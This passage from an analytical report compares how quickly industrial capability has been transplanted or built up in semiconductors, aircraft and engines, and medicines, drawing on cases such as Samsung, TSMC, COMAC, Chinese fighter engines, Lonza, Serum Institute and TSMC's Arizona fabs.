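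Samsung also copied Japan's strategy of developing two generations of memory chips at once. Japanese firms had used it to catch up with the Americans, who in the 1970s kept moving on to the next generation just as the Japanese matched the current one. Samsung developed its 4-megabit and 16-megabit chips at the same time. Chin Dae-Je, who led the 16-megabit team, had come from IBM in 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*, IBM gave him a two-month bonus when he left because it wanted somebody to break Japan's hold on memory.

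Two technical gambles then helped Samsung overtake its Japanese rivals. It moved early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, which required 20% more investment but raised output by 80%, so each chip needed a third less capital. It also stacked its memory cells above the wafer's surface. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, put theirs in trenches and had to change method partway through development. In 1991 Samsung became the first company to mass-produce 16-megabit chips, and in 1992 it became the largest maker of DRAM.

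In 1989 South Korea still did not have a full cluster. It imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment and exported about 90% of its chips.

### Why memory was quicker than logic

A memory chip consists mostly of one small circuit repeated many times, and it follows an industry standard, so a computer maker can buy DRAM from Samsung or Toshiba, whichever is cheaper. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the yield of a few products that sell in enormous numbers. Shin describes memory as the most capital-intensive and least design-intensive kind of chip, which suited a company with money and experience of mass production. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory often helped little with the next, so newcomers may also have had a fresh chance every few years.

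A logic foundry has to make hundreds of different designs. In 2009, TSMC's yields at 40 nm still varied widely between products because of how their designers had laid them out. Each customer also has to fit its design to the foundry's process before it sees a working chip, and redo much of that work if it changes foundry. Tsao compares chip designers to travellers who go back to a hotel they know. A company entering logic needs designers' trust as well as the low prices and reliable chips that can win orders in memory.

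Memory later became harder to enter too, and no other country has taken the lead since South Korea did. Shin attributes this partly to how fast Samsung could bring new chips into mass production. Samsung was the only major chipmaker with design and production on the same site, and engineers from both worked together on each new chip. This supports the idea that some chipmaking knowledge is local, although Samsung's heavy investment makes the effect of sharing a site hard to isolate.

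### The projects that failed

China started ahead of both Taiwan and South Korea. It made its first integrated circuit in 1965, when its industry was at least as sophisticated as Japan's, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019). But state laboratories did the research while separate factories did the manufacturing, and the Cultural Revolution undid much of the progress. By 1985 the factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets.

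In the early 1990s, Project 908 gave that factory's operator, Huajing, 2 billion yuan (about $377 million) and a partnership with the US company Lucent. The project took eight years to go from idea to production, and by then its chips were out of date. Lucent supplied a library of design elements, but Huajing's engineers did not know what products to make, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance*. Foreign customers with their own designs would have solved that problem.

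China's State Council approved Project 909 in March 1996. The project's company, Huahong, avoided delays by letting its Japanese partner, NEC, copy an existing plant and staff it mainly with Japanese engineers. DRAM production began on schedule in 1999, but local engineers learned less than they would have by running the plant themselves. When the memory market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in one year, and Huahong soon changed its partner and business model. Huahong survived, and the Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) lists it among China's leading chip firms.

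GlobalFoundries is a more worrying example for a rich government, because it started close to the leading edge. Abu Dhabi's state investors and AMD formed it in 2009 from AMD's factories, mainly in Dresden, and it built a large fab in New York. It announced its own 7 nm process in September 2016 (Shen 2016, *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing*) and gave it up less than two years later. Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said fewer customers were designing for the most advanced nodes (IEEE Spectrum, *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*).

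AMD announced its move to TSMC on the same day that GlobalFoundries announced it was stopping work on 7 nm (McLellan, 2018, *And Then There Were Three*). The announcements don't show whether GlobalFoundries stopped because it was losing its main customer or AMD left because GlobalFoundries was stopping. Either way, GlobalFoundries, unlike TSMC, had too few customers to share the cost of 7 nm. Its exit left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel making leading-edge logic chips.

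| Case | Start | Time to first product | Time to parity | Time to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, from the RCA licence | 1976 | 1 year | about 24 years | 42 years |
| TSMC alone | 1987 | under 1 year | about 13 years | 31 years |
| Samsung in memory | 1983 | 1 year | 6–8 years | 9 years |
| Project 908 | about 1990 | 8 years | never | never |
| Project 909 | 1996 | 3 years | never | never |
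| GlobalFoundries | 2009 | inherited working fabs | started near parity, gave up after 9 years | never |

A quick first product is a poor predictor of parity. Project 909 had its first product after three years but never came close to parity. Taiwan had one after a year and took another 23 years to reach parity. These times also depend on the starting dates chosen. Counting Samsung from 1983 leaves out its earlier work on simpler chips, and counting TSMC from 1987 leaves out ITRI's earlier work. The time needed to take the lead is the hardest to predict because it depends on mistakes by the leading firms. Samsung benefited from Toshiba and NEC's choice of trench capacitors, and TSMC benefited from Intel's delays.

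### What the successes shared, and what still holds

Taiwan and Samsung both had access to foreign technology, but so did entrants that failed. Access may be necessary, but it isn't enough. It also tends to shrink as a newcomer improves. Hitachi gave the Korean firm Goldstar its technology for two generations of memory but refused it for the 16-megabit chip. Today an entrant in an allied country can still buy the best machines, but only three companies run leading-edge logic processes in volume, and they have little reason to teach a rival. The process RCA licensed to Taiwan, by contrast, was an old one for watch chips.

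Having export customers better distinguishes the successes from the failures. Such customers may be easier to find now than in 2018, because AI has made 3 nm wafers scarce and companies worried about Taiwan have good reason to want another supplier. But an entrant that starts at the leading edge can't do as Taiwan did and sell simpler chips while it learns to make advanced ones.

Experienced engineers are harder to find now than in the late 1990s. Back then, Chiang sat on an industry board with people from Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, all of which made their own chips. Today, most people with recent leading-edge experience in logic work for TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Taiwanese engineers in America could return home by joining TSMC, but most TSMC engineers would have to leave home to join an entrant elsewhere. Project 909 also shows that a country's own engineers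 learn little if foreign experts do most of the work.

A new entrant would need far more long-term funding than TSMC did. The $282 million that TSMC raised by 1988 would be roughly $800 million today, while a new leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, or about 25 times as much. A rich government can afford one, but a new node arrives every two or three years, often before the last one has paid for itself. If an entrant took 13 years to reach parity, as TSMC did, and built a $20 billion fab for each of five nodes, it would spend $100 billion. Reusing machines and selling older chips would reduce the bill, but GlobalFoundries gave up on the leading edge even with those options and Abu Dhabi's money.

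## Aircraft: assembly moved in years, engines took decades

Aircraft makers, like chipmakers, depend on thousands of suppliers and on people with long experience, and few firms can do the hardest parts of the work. In 2008 Airbus opened an assembly line in China, and China and Japan each launched a programme to build a national airliner. By then China had spent more than 20 years trying to build a modern fighter engine. The industry therefore allows a comparison of transplants (the Airbus line), new entrants (the national airliners) and indigenisation (the fighter engine), and China has examples of all three.

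### Airbus in Tianjin

In 2006, Airbus agreed with Chinese partners to assemble the A320, its single-aisle jet, in Tianjin. It kept 51% of the venture, according to Payload Asia. Assembly of the first aircraft began within 15 months of the start of construction, Tianjin's mayor said at the opening in September 2008 (Airbus, 2008). The first delivery followed in 2009. Over 15 years the line delivered more than 630 aircraft, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Airbus delivers more than 630 China-assembled A320 family aircraft over 15 years*. That is about 3.5 a month, close to the four a month Airbus had planned to reach by 2011.

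Assembly moved to Tianjin quickly because factories in Europe had already done most of the manufacturing. The German broadcaster DW reported at the opening that Tianjin was assembling parts produced in Europe, on a line equivalent to the one in Hamburg. Local staff had to learn only the last stage of a process that already worked elsewhere. Transplanting a fab is harder because the new site must carry out the whole process, starting with a bare wafer. A packaging plant that receives finished wafers from Taiwan would be a closer match to the Tianjin line.

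In 2016 Airbus began building a centre at its Tianjin site to paint and fit out the larger A330. It planned to start with about 300 workers, including 70 from its European lines and nearly 50 from the A320 line next door, according to Airbus (2016). Eight years after the A320 line opened, Airbus could draw some experienced staff from Tianjin but still needed others from Europe.

A second A320 line took two and a half years from agreement in April 2023 to opening in October 2025, according to Airbus (2025). The first had taken about two years, so experience at the site did not make the second faster. Airbus still designs its aircraft in Europe.

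### Three entrants

France and West Germany set up Airbus in 1970, when American firms dominated the airliner market. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974 but sold so badly that Airbus went more than a year without an order. In 2003, after 33 years, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, 305 to 281.

Airbus had help that few entrants can expect. Its partner companies had already built airliners, it bought its engines from established makers, and European governments lent it money that it had to repay only if the aircraft sold. It also benefited from Boeing's troubles. Between 1999 and 2003, Boeing's annual deliveries fell from 620 to 281, while Airbus's rose by only 11. TSMC's rise depended on Intel's delays in much the same way.

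Japan's Mitsubishi launched a regional jet, later called the SpaceJet, in 2008 and planned to deliver the first one in 2013. It already made wings for Boeing's 787, so it could produce parts that are very hard to make. But an airliner also needs a type certificate, and to get one the maker has to prove to a regulator that the design stays safe when parts of it fail. No Japanese company had taken an airliner through that process since the 1960s.

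In 2017, more than a year after the first flight, Mitsubishi announced its fifth delay because its engineers had to rearrange electronics and wiring to meet certification rules. The larger version was also too heavy for many American regional airlines, because major carriers' pilot contracts limit the size of jets that regional partners may fly. Mitsubishi cancelled the project in 2023, after spending about ¥1 trillion, without delivering an aircraft. It had been an excellent supplier, but that had not taught it how to assemble a whole aircraft and prove it safe. Japan's chip industry is in a similar position, with strong makers of photoresist and machines but no established producer of leading-edge logic.

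China founded the state-owned company COMAC in 2008 to build the C919, a competitor to the A320 and Boeing's 737. The C919 first flew in 2017, and China's regulator certified it in September 2022, according to Fortune (2024). The A320 took about a year to go from first flight to certification in the 1980s, so inexperience may have added around four years to this stage for COMAC. China Eastern Airlines received the first C919 in December 2022 and began passenger flights in May 2023. COMAC had asked for European approval by 2026, but European test pilots did not go to Shanghai for verification flights until November 2025, according to the aviation site Fliegerfaust.

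COMAC has since struggled to build the aircraft in quantity. It planned to deliver 75 in 2025, reportedly cut the target to 25, and delivered 15 (Chen, *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*). For 2026 it aimed for about 28, the South China Morning Post reported, while its three main customers expected 33 (Chen, *China’s Airlines Expect 33 Comac C919 Deliveries In 2026*).

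By the end of September 2026, COMAC had delivered 43 C919s in total, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). The trade site AirInsight had counted 32 before the year's deliveries began, which leaves 11 for the first nine months. COMAC tends to deliver late in the year, so it could still beat its 2025 total, but 28 looks out of reach. Airbus, for comparison, intends to assemble 75 A320-family aircraft a month in 2027.

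The finished aircraft seem to work well. Each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320, according to the same Global Times report. Making more of them is harder. COMAC is short of workers and has had delays from foreign suppliers, according to the industry news service ch-aviation. A chipmaker can face the same problems as it moves from its first working chip to high output.

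COMAC also had state-owned airlines willing to take the unproven C919 with only Chinese approval, whereas Mitsubishi needed foreign customers and could not sell to them without certification. A protected home market can keep an entrant in business through many bad years, but it also removes some of the pressure to improve that export customers put on TSMC and Samsung.

### China's fighter engines

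The core of a jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine. The gas is hot enough to melt the turbine blades, so makers of advanced engines grow each blade as a single metal crystal and run cooling air through fine channels inside it. The security researcher Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that an impurity in the casting or a slight variation in a cooling hole can lead to disaster. Some flaws appear only after hundreds of hours of running, so each round of correction is slow.

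China started its WS-10 engine in 1986 to match Russia's AL-31. By 2010 it was making the engine in quantity for the J-11, a Chinese version of the Russian Su-27 fighter. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Su-27's engines.

The defence publisher Janes inferred from television footage that the WS-10 was also used on the J-10 from 2020 onwards. The J-10 has only one engine, so an engine failure can easily mean losing the aircraft. If the WS-10's use on the J-10 marks the start of dependable service, the engine took about 34 years to reach that point.

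China could not easily buy a better engine either. In 2010 it asked Russia for a large number of the engines used in the newer Su-35. Russia would supply them only in complete fighters, and in 2015 China agreed to buy 24 Su-35s for more than $2 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Russia protected its most valuable technology, as Hitachi did when it refused to license its newest memory chip to Goldstar.

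China began work in the 1990s on the more powerful WS-15, which was meant for the J-20 stealth fighter. One exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the J-20 entered service in 2017 with older engines. In 2018 an anonymous source said engineers had still not found the main cause of the trouble, although China had spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015.

China has made considerable progress since then. In 2023, an official of the state engine maker AECC declared the WS-15 ready for mass production, according to Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*. Pictures from January 2026 show what appear to be WS-15s on a J-20A in the yellow primer typical of a newly built aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026).

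In December 2026 AECC unveiled a new engine called Tianshan and said it performed comparably to leading foreign engines. Chinese fighters already use it, according to Xinhua's *China's flagship airshow opens with advanced military equipment making public debuts* (2026). It may be the WS-15 under a public name. Either way, China seems to have taken about three decades to put an engine of this class into production, and outsiders do not know how long one runs between overhauls.

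### Why stolen designs were not enough

Gilli and Gilli use the J-20 to argue that, contrary to a common belief, latecomers can't always catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that copying is worthwhile only if the imitator has the skills and equipment to use foreign know-how, and if that know-how spreads before the product is obsolete. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each has to work with the others, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts.

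Gilli and Gilli compare China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter with Germany's attempt to match the Dreadnought, a new type of battleship that Britain launched in 1906. Germany succeeded within three to five years, despite a late start and little access to British technology. China had far more help, because its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and its engineers could examine an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that China's J-20, after about 20 years of work, was still inferior in stealth, engines and software.

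Designs leave out much of what engineers know. In a large project, that tacit knowledge is spread among thousands of people, so recruiting or kidnapping one of them captures only a fragment of it. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. American officials needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for nuclear warheads because the records were poor and most of the experts had left.

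A lack of suitable tools can also be an obstacle. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union solved this problem by buying better machines from Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary, in breach of Western export controls. A country that stole a chip process could likewise be unable to use it until it obtained the necessary machines.

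China may have needed longer than Germany simply because it started further behind, so the comparison is not conclusive. Germany had only about a decade's experience of building modern warships, but it already had Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry. China in the 1990s could build only fighters of 1950s and 1960s Soviet design. Japan's F-2 fighter is better evidence for the argument. Japan was rich and technically advanced and had American help, yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much to produce.

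The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little when a few loose fasteners can expose an aircraft to radar. Their reply is weaker for chips, because a buyer can often make up for slower chips by using more of them.

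Lind (2024) points out that the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with an economy at most about 44% as large. A rival can therefore be dangerous long before it reaches parity, so the date of parity may be the wrong one to worry about. Lind's evidence concerns national power, however, and does not show that copying is easy.

The strongest counterevidence comes from events since 2019. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026) reports that China had built more than 320 J-20s by early 2025 and was adding 120 a year, although the design still has limits in stealth and weapon capacity. The United States stopped making the F-22 after fewer than 200. The J-20's engine problems, which seemed unsolvable in 2018, were apparently solved within eight years, so it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the failures of 2018 that China was stuck. Gilli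 and Gilli said only that catching up would take time and effort, and it did. The F-22 entered service in 2005, about two decades before the J-20 had comparable engines.

### The 2025 engine embargo

COMAC's C919 still relies on a foreign engine, the LEAP-1C from CFM International, a joint venture between an American and a French company. In May 2025, during a trade war with China, the US Commerce Department suspended licences to export the engine to COMAC. It lifted the suspension about five weeks later, in July, as tensions eased, according to AirInsight.

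The suspension was a rare case of a chokepoint being used. COMAC had no replacement ready, and each C919 needs two new engines, so a longer suspension would have stopped deliveries once the stock of engines ran out. Five weeks was too short to show when that would happen. The suspension also explains little of COMAC's missed target for 2025. COMAC fell 60 aircraft short, and at a rate of 75 a year it would have lost only about seven in five weeks.

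China responded by trying harder to replace the engine. AECC is speeding up work on its CJ-1000A, which is approaching final certification, according to ch-aviation. China's plan for 2026–2030 also includes faster certification and use of the engine, the South China Morning Post reported. China set up a company to develop such engines in 2009, so even if the CJ-1000A entered service in 2027, it would have taken 18 years. Airlines would then need several more years to learn whether it was dependable. An airliner engine has to run for many thousands of hours between major overhauls and burn little fuel, and success with fighter engines does not guarantee either.

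The short suspension therefore gave China a strong reason to build an alternative but denied it very little. A ban on chipmaking machines works more slowly than a ban on engines, because a fab can keep using the machines it already has as long as it can get parts and service.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

| Case | Start | First delivery or production use | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
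| Airbus in Tianjin (transplant) | 2006 | 2009, after 3 years | more than 630 aircraft in 15 years |
| Airbus (entrant) | 1970 | 1974, after 4 years | passed Boeing in 2003, after 33 years |
| SpaceJet (entrant) | 2008 | never | cancelled in 2023 |
| C919 (entrant) | 2008 | 2022, after 14 years | 15 deliveries in 2025 |
| WS-10 (indigenisation) | 1986 | by 2010, after about 24 years | on single-engined fighters from 2020, after 34 years |
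| WS-15 (indigenisation) | 1990s | apparently by 2026, after about 30 years | dependability unknown |
| CJ-1000A (indigenisation) | 2009 | not yet | close to certification |

The transplant was fastest and indigenisation slowest, as the research on learning and clusters would predict. But the number of years should not carry over directly to chips.

Safety certification makes aircraft slower to bring to market than chips. A chip designer can test samples from a new fab and discard the bad ones, and a fab with a 50% yield can still sell the good half, but nobody can sell aircraft that way. Chip engineers can also learn from thousands of chips in each batch, while engine developers have only a few expensive prototypes. A new chipmaker should therefore make its first sale much sooner than COMAC did.

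Staying competitive is harder in chips than in aircraft. The A320 entered service in 1988 and Airbus still sells updated versions of it, so COMAC could spend 14 years developing the C919 and still have a useful product. A new chip node arrives every two or three years, so a chipmaker that took 14 years to bring a process into production would be about five to seven nodes behind.

China's decades of work on fighter engines are a better guide to its attempt to build its own lithography machines than to how soon a new fab with imported machines could make good chips. Chipmaking machines, like engines, must stay extremely precise through long use, and their makers build far fewer of them than a fab makes chips. The machines also change less abruptly than chips do, and a country that cannot import them would value even an outdated one.

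## Medicines: fast transfers between experts, slow growth of new centres

Moving the production of an injectable medicine to another plant normally takes 18 to more than 30 months, according to McKinsey's *Why tech transfer may be critical to beating COVID-19*. In 2020 and 2021, vaccine makers did it in less than a year, which shows how fast skilled people can move a difficult process when they have money and an urgent reason. Several governments have tried to build whole centres of drugmaking, which took much longer.

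### Moderna's process in Switzerland

The American company Moderna had a vaccine made of genetic instructions, called messenger RNA (mRNA), wrapped in tiny droplets of fat, but it had little experience of large-scale production. On 1 May 2020 it announced an agreement with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, to make up to a billion doses a year (Lonza (2020)). According to GEN, Lonza started small-scale production at its New Hampshire site in July and large-scale production there at the end of September.

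The main plant was at Visp in the Swiss Alps, where Lonza fitted three production lines into a new factory for $210 million. The site manager said such a project normally took two years, but this one had to be finished in eight months, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss factory rushes to prepare for Moderna Covid-19 vaccine* (2020). Three teams worked around the clock. Lonza's chief executive called the heads of equipment suppliers, and machines that usually took 12 months to arrive came in four or five.

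Production at Visp began within eight months of the agreement, according to Lonza (2021), but a shortage of staff then slowed it. In April 2021 Moderna cut a delivery to Canada from 1.2 million doses to about 650,000 because of a shortfall from its European suppliers (Cyprus Mail, 2021). That month Lonza was still looking for about 100 of the roughly 200 people it needed to run the three lines, and its chief executive expected full capacity by late June (Miller, 2021). The Swiss government lent it 29 specialists. An official review later judged that they had helped but that Lonza would probably have found enough staff without them, according to The Swiss Times' *Confederation assesses personnel leasing for vaccine production positively* (2023).

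AFP (2021) reported in June that the output of Lonza's four lines in Switzerland and New Hampshire was 400 million doses a year, the rate Lonza had planned. If that was actual output and not just capacity, Lonza had finished scaling up about 13 months after the agreement. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) explains that Lonza limited the risk by adding identical lines instead of designing a bigger one.

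Moderna wound down production at Visp in 2023, three years into a ten-year agreement, because demand had fallen and its own American plant could meet the remaining demand.

### Oxford's process in India

As of January 2020, Oxford University researchers had never made more than a few thousand doses of any vaccine of the type they would develop against the coronavirus, according to the university's Jenner Institute. Their vaccine used a harmless adenovirus, grown in living cells, to carry a coronavirus gene into the body. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, joined the project in March. The drug company AstraZeneca took the lead in May and extended production to 12 countries.

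Serum was already making the vaccine by 22 July 2020, about four months after joining (Science Chronicle, 2020). By 23 November it had made 40 million doses, though no regulator had yet approved the vaccine, according to Medical Xpress' *India first priority for vaccine delivery* (2020). Serum promised 100 million doses a month for early 2021 but didn't reach that rate until July, 16 months after joining. Its chief executive partly blamed India's limits on exports, which had cut off income he wanted to spend on expansion, and asked the government for $400 million (Fortune, 2021). By October, Serum had converted more buildings and was making 220–240 million doses a month, according to BusinessDay.

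The Oxford team had designed its process to be easy to copy. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs* (Joe, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers used standard equipment and removed a filtration step that would have been awkward at large scale. They also cut the starter virus needed for each batch more than 30-fold, so one 200-litre batch could supply starter virus for the whole world. Pandemic travel limits made visits difficult, so the team relied on shared documents as far as possible. A central laboratory kept studying the process and passing on improvements.

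This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people have to pass on tacit knowledge in person, because most of the know-how was already at the receiving plants. Staff at many of them had never handled an adenovirus, but they had grown cells in steel or plastic tanks for years and knew how to keep the tanks sterile. Even an experienced company may need many people for an internal transfer. Pfizer used 50 of its experts, from 20 areas, to refit its plant in Kalamazoo, Michigan, according to *From lab to mass production*.

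### Where transfers went wrong

Some experienced contractors failed. Emergent BioSolutions in Maryland was making both AstraZeneca's vaccine and Johnson & Johnson's when contamination forced it to discard 75 million doses and stop production for months. Novasep's Belgian plant had low yields of AstraZeneca's vaccine. Many companies took part in AstraZeneca's network, but Serum made about 60% of the doses, according to *Contrasting academic approaches to COVID-19 vaccine production and distribution* (Contreras and Shadlen, 2024).

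A transfer can go badly when the owner of the process lacks manufacturing experience, as happened with the American company Novavax. It had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only plant in 2019. It then tried to transfer its process to factories in the United States, Europe and Asia at once. King reports that yields were a problem and purity varied between sites. Its partners included Serum and other capable manufacturers, yet European approval came only in December 2021, a year after Moderna's American authorisation. A chipmaker could run into the same trouble if it licenses a process from a laboratory rather than from a company already producing in volume.

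Permission to copy a vaccine is not enough either. Researchers in Texas left their COVID-19 vaccine unpatented and helped manufacturers in India and Indonesia make it. Those partners produced about 100 million doses, compared with more than 3 billion doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. Contreras and Shadlen attribute part of the difference to AstraZeneca's ability to teach many partners at once, though the Texas vaccine also arrived a year later, when the world already had plenty of doses.

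### Afrigen, which had no teacher

In June 2021 the World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences for poorer countries, chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach others to make it. No company with a working process agreed to help, but Afrigen's scientists reproduced Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory by early 2022, using public information.

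Turning a laboratory batch into reliable production took far longer. Toxicology results came in April 2025. *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in May 2026, nearly five years after its selection, Afrigen received a certificate to make doses for early clinical trials. Lonza took eight months to start commercial production.

Afrigen's lack of a teacher explains only part of that gap. Lonza also had a factory, far more money and customers waiting, while demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed before Afrigen had one to sell. Afrigen has still passed its knowledge to 15 partners, some of which are working on other diseases. Their main difficulty now is finding buyers, since their products will probably cost more than those of established companies. In its next phase, the programme aims for self-sustaining production in at least ten countries by 2030 (Medicines Patent Pool,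 2025).

Transfer was therefore quick when the receiver was already an expert and a capable owner helped throughout, but otherwise it took years or produced little.

### Ireland, Singapore and Songdo

Three governments set out to create the receivers' expertise. They started by persuading established companies to build plants rather than by inventing medicines, and local people learned by working in those plants.

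| | Ireland | Singapore | Songdo, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pfizer's arrival near Cork, 1969 | Tuas Biomedical Park, late 1990s | Samsung Biologics, 2011 |
| Tax | At first none on export profits, later a low rate on all profits | Tax holidays for chosen investors | Relief for ventures with foreign investors |
| Sites | Serviced industrial land near a deep harbour | Reclaimed land with power, steam and waste treatment ready | Reclaimed land on favourable terms |
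| Training | University courses, and a national training plant from 2011 | Paid placements at companies' plants abroad | Company training, and later a centre on the Irish model |
| Time to world scale | About 30 years | About 10 years | 7 years |

Ireland was a leading exporter of medicines by about 2000, and its exports reached about €100 billion in 2024. That figure overstates production there, because companies also book profits in Ireland for tax reasons. Nearly all the large plants belong to foreign companies that do most of their research elsewhere. After more than 50 years, Ireland has excellent factories and skilled staff but still depends on other countries for most new products.

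Singapore's biomedical output rose from about S$6 billion in 2000 to about S$23 billion in 2006. Its ten-year rise looks less impressive given that foreign drug companies had run plants there since the 1970s.

Samsung Biologics makes other companies' protein drugs, much as a foundry makes other companies' chips. It opened its first plant within about two years of its founding in 2011, and it had the largest capacity of any such contractor in 2018, when its third plant began commercial production. But it built in Songdo, where the Korean company Celltrion had started in 2002 with American technology. Samsung also brought money and experience of building cleanrooms from its chip business, and its customers handed over processes that already worked. Its seven-year rise is therefore a good guide to how fast a rich industrial group can expand contract production, but not to how long a country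 needs to develop a drug industry from nothing.

### Puerto Rico after Section 936

Puerto Rico's drug industry grew up around a tax break. Section 936 of the US tax code, introduced in 1976, effectively freed American companies from federal tax on profits they earned on the island. Drugmakers benefited more than most, because they could assign valuable patents to a Puerto Rican subsidiary and earn much of their profit there. In 1996 Congress closed the scheme to newcomers but let existing users keep using it for ten more years.

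Manufacturing employment in Puerto Rico roughly halved between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, but drugmaking held up better than industries such as clothing. When Hurricane Maria struck in 2017, the island still made just under 10% of the medicines Americans used, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2025 Amgen announced an expansion there worth about $650 million, and Eli Lilly announced one worth about $1.2 billion.

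The subsidy never fully ended, so this is weak evidence that a cluster can outlive its subsidy. Many companies reorganised their Puerto Rican operations as foreign subsidiaries, which let them postpone US tax on the profits, and the island's government kept its own taxes on them low. Existing plants were also expensive to leave, since a drugmaker that moves production has to satisfy regulators again. The safest conclusion is that factories can last for decades after a government withdraws its main incentive while new investment and jobs decline, although the Tennessee Valley did better after its federal money ended.

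Survival of that kind would be less valuable in chipmaking, because a leading-edge fab has to keep upgrading, while a drug plant can make the same pill for 20 years.

### Bringing drug ingredients home

Rich countries were losing the manufacture of ingredients for old medicines while they competed for plants that made new ones. In the early 1970s, India removed patents on medicines and protected only the methods of making them. Indian manufacturers could then sell a drug patented elsewhere if they found another way to make it. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* points out that a copier can make an identical version of a simple chemical drug without the owner's process details. State-owned factories trained many of the engineers who later founded private companies, much as ITRI did in Taiwan.

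From the 1990s, China took over much of the bulk chemistry and fermentation with large plants and low prices. The last American plant to make penicillin's key ingredients closed in 2004. India itself came to rely on China for most of its imported drug ingredients.

COVID-19 prompted several attempts to reverse this. In June 2020 President Emmanuel Macron promised to bring paracetamol production back to France within three years, but the French company Seqens was still completing its plant in 2025. India did better with penicillin. It launched a subsidy scheme in 2020, and Aurobindo Pharma opened a large plant in 2024. Chinese producers then cut their prices, and by 2025 the Indian government was considering a minimum import price to protect the plant.

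The United States gave the start-up Phlow a $354 million contract in 2020 to make essential medicines and their ingredients. Five years later, American plants still made only about a tenth, by volume, of the active ingredients in the country's medicines. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to fill a national reserve of ingredients. Under threat of tariffs, drug companies also promised that year to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. Eli Lilly expected its new plants to start production within five years, so 2026 is too early to judge them. Most of the promised money is for patented drugs, whose prices are high enough to cover American costs.

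Rich countries know how to make penicillin and paracetamol, but they lack buyers willing to pay more for a local product year after year. Leading-edge chips, by contrast, sell for high prices, but few companies can make them.

### Why a fab is harder to move than a vaccine line

Lonza's three lines at Visp cost about 1% as much as a leading-edge fab and needed about 200 operators. Lonza could raise output by installing another line beside the first. But a fab needs its whole sequence of machines, so a delay in one type can hold up the rest.

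Vaccine engineers also get results sooner than chip engineers. In Oxford's large-scale process, workers harvested the virus about six days after starting the final culture, though purification and testing added time. If each correction has to wait for a finished product, a vaccine plant can try dozens of changes a year, while a fab can try about four.

Oxford's scientists made their vaccine easier to transfer by leaving out a step and accepting slightly more impurity, within safe limits. Chip engineers have much less freedom to simplify, because the transistors that make a node valuable depend on the difficult steps. Governments also paid for vaccine production before anyone knew the vaccines would work, and the vaccines' owners needed outside factories to meet demand. The closest match to Lonza and Serum in chipmaking is TSMC's own plants abroad, because TSMC has a strong incentive to help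 them.

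## TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix is the best current test of replicating a Taiwanese fab abroad. The company had tried to do this in the United States once before.

### WaferTech, the first attempt

In 1996 TSMC and three American chip companies founded WaferTech in Camas, Washington. The fab cost about $1.2 billion and started production in 1998. The process transferred well enough, and the fab is still running. In a 2022 Brookings Institution podcast, Morris Chang said he had naively expected its costs to be comparable with Taiwan's. They were about 50% higher, and 25 years of effort had not closed the gap. TSMC bought out its partners but never expanded the site into a large complex.

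WaferTech went from founding to output in about two years, less than half the time the first Arizona fab needed. Chang regretted WaferTech because of the cost.

### Promised dates and real ones

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, planning to spend $12 billion and make 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm from 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, but the fab reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, the year originally planned. It used 4 nm, an improved version of the 5 nm process.

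Fab 2's schedule slipped further. In December 2022 TSMC said the fab would produce 3 nm chips in 2026. It delayed this to 2027 or 2028 in January 2024, and to 2028 that April. In January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October the chief executive, C.C. Wei, narrowed it to the third quarter, according to a transcript published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

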